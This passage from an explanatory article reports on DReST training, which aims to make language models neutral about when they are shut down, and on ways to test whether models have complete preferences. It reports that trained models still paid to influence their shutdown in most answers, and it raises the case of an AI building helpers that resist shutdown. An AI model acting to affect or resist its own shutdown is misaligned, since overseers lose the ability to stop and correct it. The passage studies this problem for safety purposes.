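| Gemma 4 12B | 0.02, 0.76 | 98%, 93% | 91%, 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.06, 0.65 | 86%, 66% | 76%, 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.04, 0.88 | 94%, 75% | 93%, 71% |

DReST taught the models to vary how long they ran while almost always picking the better result available at the chosen length. The change carried over to a kind of problem not used in training, in which the models could only shift the odds of shutdown. But a neutral model would never pay to shift those odds, and the trained models still paid in at least 66% of their answers on the main test. They also paid less often when the gain was small. A neutral model would ignore the size of a gain that comes only from running longer, so the trained models apparently still gave that gain some weight.

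The models had not simply become more random overall. They still influenced shutdown at least 95% of the time when doing so raised the score at some length and lowered it at none, and at most 8% of the time when it lowered both the score at each length and the expected score. Raising the untrained Qwen model's sampling temperature to 1.6, which made its answers more random, changed how often it influenced shutdown by only about two percentage points.

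Thorstad's main objection is that not caring about length makes a model perform worse. In the training prompt above, a model that always chooses the longer run scores 9, whereas one that picks the length at random averages 7. This gap grows without limit as the longer run becomes more valuable. Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness gives both models the maximum score, because it compares each result only with the best possible result at the chosen length.

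The team suggests that companies keep the training environments they already planned to use, add clear ways for the AI to affect when it stops, such as asking for more time, and train with DReST. They hope the AI will then be useful in tasks where it can't affect how long it runs, and neutral once deployed. They have yet to test whether neutral agents are useful in the ordinary sense. Neutrality also doesn't stop an AI from building helpers that resist shutdown, if they are worth building however long the AI itself runs. One team member replied that exact copies of the AI would be neutral too, and that a neutral AI won't go to extra trouble to build other helpers in secret.

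### Measuring whether models have complete preferences

If capability brings coherence, models' preferences should become more consistent as the models improve. *Utility Engineering* (2025) elicited language models' preferences, computed utilities from them, and concluded that the models have "coherent, emergent value systems". It treats whether the models act to maximize those utilities as a further question. That distinction matters for premise 2, because a model can state consistent preferences without acting on them.

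There are also reasons to expect the opposite trend. Bales cites Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 essay proposing a "hot mess" theory that more intelligent agents behave less coherently. Many animals come closer than people to satisfying the axioms of expected utility, perhaps because an agent that notices finer distinctions has more preferences to keep consistent. However, incoherence in this sense includes erratic behaviour, and an erratic agent can have complete preferences but act on them badly.

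A model that picks A half the time and B half the time might be indifferent, have a preferential gap or be answering erratically. Measuring how much its answers vary between runs doesn't show which. Improving A slightly distinguishes indifference from a gap, as it did for the two pots of money and the Fabergé egg. If the model is offered A and the improved A, it should reliably choose the improved A if it has a gap, but waver if it is erratic.

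Cullen and colleagues' tests come close to doing so. Their models chose decisively between results of the same length and varied their choice between results of different lengths, although the scores offered differed from prompt to prompt. A more direct test would offer only the weaker short result and the stronger long one, and check whether the choice stayed random. Their comparison models also give some evidence about training. Before any fine-tuning, the four models' randomness scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.23, and ordinary training lowered every score, to between 0.02 and 0.06.

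A test for randomness would also miss the kind of gap that began the debate about subagents. David and John keep whichever they have, anchovy or pepperoni, rather than choosing at random. A researcher who never gives a model a starting option could mistake this behavior for a preference. To find such a gap in a model, the researcher would have to give it A and offer to trade for B, then give it B and offer to trade for A, and see whether it refuses both times, even when the option offered is slightly improved.
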